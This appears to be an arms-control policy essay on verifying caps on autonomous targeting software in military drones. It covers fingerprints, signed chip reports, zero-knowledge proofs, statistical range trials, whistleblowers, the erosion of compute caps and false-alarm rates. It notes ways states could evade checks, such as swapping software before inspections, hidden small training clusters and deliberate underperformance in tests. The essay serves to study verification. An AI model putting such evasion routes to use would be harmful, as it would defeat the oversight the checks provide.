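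A match means the drone has loaded the version inspectors tested, as long as the security chip reports accurately. It doesn't measure how capable that version is, so it only helps if the earlier test was sound. It also can't detect a second computer hidden in the airframe, or software a crew loads after the inspector leaves. A mismatch is hard to interpret too, because correcting a spelling mistake on the operator's screen changes the fingerprint as much as adding a new way to hunt vehicles.

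A state could give its rival the fingerprint of each new software version on the day of release without revealing any code. If a drone later appeared to have chosen its own target in an attack, the state would have to produce the version with the matching fingerprint for testing and could not substitute a more restricted one.

Software companies use fingerprints every day, and many commercial processors can sign a report of what they have loaded. The weak point is the secret key used to sign the report. In 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts such keys from modern server processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine. An army always has that access to its own drones, so a treaty would require chips that are much more resistant to tampering, and both sides would have to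 trust whoever made them.

A more ambitious method, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a particular answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues reported producing such a proof for a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. That is fast enough for an audit, but too slow for a drone to produce a proof for each video frame during an attack.

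### Tests on site

None of these methods measures skill directly. Inspectors could do that only by picking a drone from a squadron and flying it on a range.

Suppose the cap forbids any drone that can find the right vehicle unaided in more than half of its trials. A drone exactly at the cap could succeed 55 times in 100 by luck, so inspectors need a margin. If they declare a breach only at 59 successes or more, they will wrongly flag a drone at the cap about 4% of the time, but they will catch a drone with a true success rate of 60% only about 62% of the time. If they run 400 trials and declare a breach only at more than 216 successes, they will catch the 60% drone 99% of the time and wrongly flag a drone at the cap about 5% of the time.

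The result applies only to one drone, running one version of its software, on that terrain. The trials would not detect deliberate underperformance or any ability they did not call for. Test ranges and trained crews already exist, so a state could start such tests sooner than it could build new chips. The obstacle is political, because the state would have to let a rival watch 400 attack runs.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

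Spies and insiders can reveal things that inspectors have no right to see. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly disclosed a nuclear facility at Natanz that Iran had not declared to international inspectors. The inspectors visited it the following year. Such tips are most useful when a treaty lets inspectors visit undeclared sites to check them.

Intercepted messages, captured drones and interviews with engineers could reveal what a military AI system does in service, including functions its owners never show on a test range. Governments have long experience with these methods. But they cannot count on finding a source, and they may be unable to publish their evidence without exposing the person who supplied it. Other states would then have to take the accusation on trust. A rival could also plant a false story to provoke an inspection of a sensitive base.

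If a treaty depended on whistleblowers, they would probably expose American breaches more often than Chinese ones, because a Chinese engineer who discovers a breach has fewer places to report it than an American one.

### Why weapons are harder to check than data centres

Training a small model takes far fewer chips than training one at the 10²⁶ cap. If the Wren's targeting software took 10²¹ operations to train, 100,000 times fewer than the cap, 29 of the same chips could train it in one day. They would fit in a cupboard and use as much electricity as a few dozen homes. Satellites would not detect them, and inspectors who checked a sample of the country's chips would almost certainly miss them. The finished model runs on a small processor inside the drone, of a kind also sold for cameras and cars, so a register of advanced chips would not include that processor.

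Software updates also make a cap hard to verify. A technician can copy new software to a drone in minutes and put the approved version back before inspectors arrive. A tamper-proof log inside each drone could record every version loaded, but inspectors could rely on it only if the owner could not replace the log along with the software.

Military secrecy adds to the problem, because inspecting a drone base can help a rival plan an attack on it. Inspecting a company's data centre can expose trade secrets, but it does not usually carry that risk.

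Tests reveal tactics as well. After 400 trials an observer would know from what height the Wren searches, how it approaches and which kinds of camouflage defeat it. Engineers could hide some of this by running the software in a sealed box that takes in agreed test pictures and shows only "pass" or "fail". Britain and Norway built a prototype on this principle for nuclear warheads. It measured radiation and showed the inspector a simple result instead of the data. With AI, the host would have to believe that the box did not record the model, and the inspector would have to believe that the model in the box was the one on the drones, which a fingerprint could help confirm. The test pictures would also have to stay secret from the host until the last moment.

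### How a cap on computing power wears away

A treaty might cap the number of operations used to train a model, because computing power is easier to measure than a model's skill. This cap weakens over time even if everyone obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and training methods become three times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer that stays within the limit can train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations when states signed the treaty. The equivalent figure rises to 9 × 10²⁶ after two years and 27 × 10²⁶ after three.

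A threefold yearly improvement is realistic for language models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Over two years, the cap would become about 3 times looser if the halving time were 14 months and about 28 times looser if it were 5. Software that recognises tanks may improve at a different rate.

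Negotiators could lower the cap as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the cap would have to fall to a third of its value every year, reaching about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years. But a lower cap makes breaches harder to find. A forbidden run could then need only 3,200 chips working for 100 days, instead of 29,000, and newer chips would reduce the number further. Governments would also have to agree on how fast methods were improving, which depends partly on research that each keeps secret.

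A cap on test performance would not erode in this way, since 50 hits in 100 trials means the same next year if the trials stay the same. But inspectors could check it only by testing the weapon, which would require much more intrusive access than counting a quantity from a distance. Diplomats would have to choose between this cap and one that is easier to verify but gradually stops limiting what they care about.

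### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly good test can flag more compliant upgrades than breaches. Suppose a state makes 200 software upgrades in a year, and 10 of them exceed the cap. A test that catches 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the compliant upgrades would flag 8 breaches and 19 compliant upgrades.

| | Over the cap | Within the cap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
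| Cleared | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 alarms, about 30%, are correct. Compliant upgrades are so much more common than violations that even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms, although the test isn't especially bad. The proportion of correct alarms falls as compliance improves. If only 2 of the 200 upgrades broke the cap, the same test would give on average 1.6 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones.

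Inspectors could put the 27 flagged upgrades through a second test with the same error rates. If the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, about six real breaches and two false alarms would remain flagged, so roughly three in four flags would be correct. But the inspectors would miss nearly four of the 10 breaches instead of two. If the tests share a weakness, such as relying on the same photographs that make some harmless upgrades look dangerous, the second would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

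For friendly governments, 19 false alarms a year would mainly mean time lost in meetings. Rivals might treat some of them as evidence of bad faith, or suspect the inspectors of raising them to get a closer look at the weapons. A treaty could reduce this danger by sending each alarm to a private joint commission before either side accused the other in public. The United States and the Soviet Union used such a commission for disputes over missile defence.

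### Is partial verification enough?

Supporters of imperfect checks argue that verification needs to catch only the breaches that matter. Paul Nitze, a leading American arms negotiator of the Cold War, told the Senate in 1988 that verification is effective if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. A state that secretly exceeded the cap on 50 of its 5,000 drones would gain little. To gain more, it would have to involve more technicians and crews at more bases, and any of those people might talk.

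Weak verification methods can also be effective in combination. If satellites, inspections and informants each have a 40% chance of revealing a breach, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A government that is unsure which method will expose it may decide not to risk a breach. Even partial information also helps the other side, which would otherwise have to guess at its rival's capabilities and might prepare for the worst.

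The opposing argument is that partial checks mainly restrain honest governments. A government that obeys the cap gives up a real capability, which gives an advantage to a rival that cheats. If the checks find nothing, legislators may conclude that the danger has passed and stop paying for defences against it. The 78% figure also depends on the three methods failing independently, and a competent cheat would try to defeat them all at once, for example by having a small closed team train the model at a site that already has a good reason to be secret.

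Under Nitze's standard, each side is right about a different kind of breach. A country that wants more chips, data centres or drones than a treaty allows has to buy and build them over months or years, so partial checks have many chances to detect the breach and the other side has time to react. A hidden autonomous function gives no such warning, because the army can send one file to all 5,000 drones overnight and have the full advantage by morning. Crews may not need new training, since the drones would do more of the work themselves. A rival would probably get its first good evidence of this kind of breach on the battlefield.

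Negotiators could accept partial checks on the number and range of armed drones and on the largest training runs. If they also banned a function that can be hidden, each government would still have to plan its defences in case the other side switched it on.
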